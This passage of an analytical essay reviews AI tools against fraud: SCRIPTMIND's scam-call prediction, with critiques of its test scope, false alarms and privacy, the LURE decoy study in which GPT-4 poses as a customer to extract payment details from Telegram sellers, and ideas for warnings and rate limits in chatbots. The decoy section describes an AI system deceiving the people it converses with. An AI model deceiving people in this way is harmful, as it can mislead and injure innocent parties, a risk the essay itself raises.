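*SCRIPTMIND* uses a crime script to make that possible during a phone call. Its developers, some of whom work for the Korean National Police Agency, started with 571 recorded calls in which scammers posed as prosecutors. They labelled the scammers' statements by purpose, such as introducing a false identity or asking whether the victim knew about a bank account. Then they tested whether one purpose followed another more often than chance would predict. The more frequent a sequence is, the more likely it is to be scripted rather than improvised.

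The developers trained small language models on parts of these calls to spot a scam, predict the scammer's next statement and explain its purpose. The idea is that people will stop doubting the warning if they read a prediction and then hear the caller say almost exactly that.

The best model, a Korean one with 10.8 billion parameters, classified 98 percent of the test conversations correctly. GPT-4o, without special training, classified 90 percent correctly. Another language model scored their predictions of the next statement, giving the trained model 0.68 and GPT-4o 0.45. The two models scored almost the same for explaining the scammer's purpose (0.80 and 0.78).

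These results come from a narrow test in which all the scam calls used the same pretext and all the legitimate conversations involved a real police officer issuing a summons. The set contained no calls from a bank's fraud department, a debt collector or a worried relative. The model might miss a different scam, and the comparison with GPT-4o partly reflects how much each model had learned about this particular script.

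The developers also tested whether the predictions make people more suspicious. They played a scripted scam call to 98 volunteers split into three groups. One group got no warning, another got a single warning when the caller asked about money, and the third saw a prediction at every stage. The table shows the average suspicion scores.

| Stage of the call | Predictions | Single warning | No warning |
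|---|---|---|---|
| Fake case introduced | 5.63 | 5.40 | 5.07 |
| Victim's alleged involvement | 5.60 | 4.77 | 4.80 |
| "Recorded investigation" | 4.63 | 3.87 | 4.13 |
| Request for financial information | 6.27 | 6.00 | 5.23 |
| Summons | 5.73 | 5.63 | 4.43 |

The table gives only weak support for the developers' conclusion that continuous predictions protect people better than a single warning. The groups differed significantly at the last two stages (p = 0.039 and 0.024), but there the single-warning group was almost as suspicious as the group with predictions. Most of the difference was between people who got some help and people who got none. With five stages tested, p-values of this size are also weaker evidence than they would be from a single test.

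Unlike real victims, the volunteers knew in advance that the caller might be a scammer and had nothing to lose. The test also measured suspicion, not whether they hung up. Its most useful finding may be that suspicion fell during the first three stages in the groups both with and without predictions. A warning that arrives only when the caller asks for money has to raise suspicion that has already fallen.

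### False alarms on private calls

Even with 98 percent accuracy, a model would raise many false alarms in everyday use because most calls are not scams. The best model wrongly flagged about 1 percent of all the test conversations, or about 2 percent of the legitimate ones, which made up half the test. At these rates, if 1,000 of a million calls were scams, the model would catch 980 of them and raise nearly 20,000 false alarms, or about 20 for each scam.

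A chat with a friend should cause fewer false alarms than a police summons. But the system checks a call repeatedly, and each check could raise a false alarm. Too many would teach people to ignore the system. False alarms could also do direct harm if they led someone to hang up on a real police officer or a bank that was trying to stop a fraud. GPT-4o flagged about 20 percent of the legitimate conversations, so a general-purpose model of that generation would have raised many more false alarms than this system.

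Listening to every call also raises a privacy problem. The developers chose small models partly so that the system could run on the user's own phone. They designed it to ask the user for consent, let them turn monitoring off and show the warning only to them. But the other person on the call hasn't agreed to be monitored and may be discussing something private.

The same approach could work in an encrypted messaging app, because the phone decrypts messages to display them. Romance baiting would be harder to detect than a phone scam. A detector would have to analyse weeks of friendly conversation, possibly across several apps, and the user may not want software to judge a relationship. A model that uses the crime script might recognise the order of events in scams that message filters missed, such as a new friend moving to a private channel and later mentioning an investment. *SCRIPTMIND*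 hasn't been tested on anything like that.

Scammers can also prepare victims for warnings, for example by claiming that criminals have tampered with the victim's phone or by producing a forged court document. Showing the victim the scammer's likely next step is harder to counter, because the scammer would have to depart from the script to prove the prediction wrong.

### Decoy victims

Defenders can also use a model to play the part of a victim. Yao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *The Imitation Game*, built LURE, which looks for suspicious offers on the messaging app Telegram and starts conversations with the sellers. GPT-4 poses as a casual customer and steers the conversation towards payment. The system can also read account details in images, where sellers put about 42 percent of them.

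The researchers searched 98 groups and channels and reported on 53 accounts. Fifteen never replied, eight ended the conversation, and 30 gave at least one way to pay. LURE collected 62 payment details, mostly for Alipay, WeChat Pay and the cryptocurrency USDT. Yao and colleagues count the 30 as cases where the seller believed the model was a person, but this is hard to establish because a seller who wants money may send payment details even to a suspected bot.

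Payment details could be valuable because freezing a mule account that serves many victims stops all of their payments, and a decoy can find the account before a real victim loses anything. The study doesn't show how well this would work, because the researchers shared no information with third parties and deleted their data at the end.

It isn't clear that the sellers were fraudsters either. They offered paid sexual video chats, which can be a front for blackmail or a way to take money and deliver nothing. But such chats are also a real service, whose legal status varies between countries. The researchers bought nothing, so they could not tell which sellers would have delivered. A false alarm could mean deceiving a sex worker and, if the details went to a bank, freezing that person's income. Anyone acting on an account would first need further evidence, such as a complaint from someone who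 had paid.

LURE takes part in the conversation, so it doesn't need to read messages between other people. This avoids one of the privacy problems of scanning and means LURE would also work in an encrypted app. However, it deceives the people it talks to. A researcher checked every message before LURE sent it, which limited the harm but also kept the study small.

Yao and colleagues hope that large numbers of decoys will eventually waste so much of offenders' time that scams become unprofitable. Half of LURE's conversations lasted three rounds or fewer, too short to waste much time. Decoys would hurt offenders most where people handle the conversations, as in the compounds. If offenders use a model too, each wasted conversation might cost them only a few cents. One seller in the study already used an automated account to greet customers.

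### What this suggests for AI products

None of these studies tested warnings or delays inside a chatbot, so the following is inference. Instead of refusing a doubtful request, a developer could show a warning, ask about the user's purpose or slow down the user's account.

A warning would probably work best on people who are curious or acting on impulse. The decoy warnings reduced attempts to enter by roughly a third. In the earlier invented example about payment messages, a warning that deterred 30 percent of offenders would stop 270 of the 900 criminal requests that a refusal blocked, while honest users could read it and continue. That may be acceptable for a payment reminder, but not for a request to help abuse a child.

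Fraud groups would probably click past a warning, as the most persistent Pornhub users did. A warning that the developer monitors accounts and can report them might worry these groups more. Such a threat is more believable from a company that knows who pays for the account than from a search engine on Tor. The warning would also have to be rare, because writers, nurses and security staff who saw one every day would soon stop reading it.

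Honest users can easily explain why they want help, but an offender can lie, so a model that simply believes the answer would offer no protection. The answer could still be useful if it conflicts with a later request. If a user who claimed to be a security tester later asks what the client would pay for silence, the contradiction gives the developer a reason to intervene.

Slowing an account down is similar to holding a payment. It should affect labour uplift more than information uplift, because someone who needs one piece of advice can wait a day. With a limit of 1,000 messages a day per account, the dating-app studio that Anthropic banned would have needed about 170 accounts. That would only inconvenience a group that can open accounts in bulk, so a limit would also require checks on who opens them. Honest businesses that answer many customers would need a way to get the limit raised,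 but the studio would surely have applied for a higher limit too.

Developers could test some of this with the method Prichard and colleagues used. They could show a warning to a random half of the users who make one kind of borderline request, show the others a neutral page that takes as long to dismiss, and count how many in each group continue. Developers would not see who took the request to another chatbot unless several companies ran the trial together. For the most serious requests, they should refuse everyone and test only whether adding a warning or a helpline link makes people less likely to ask again.
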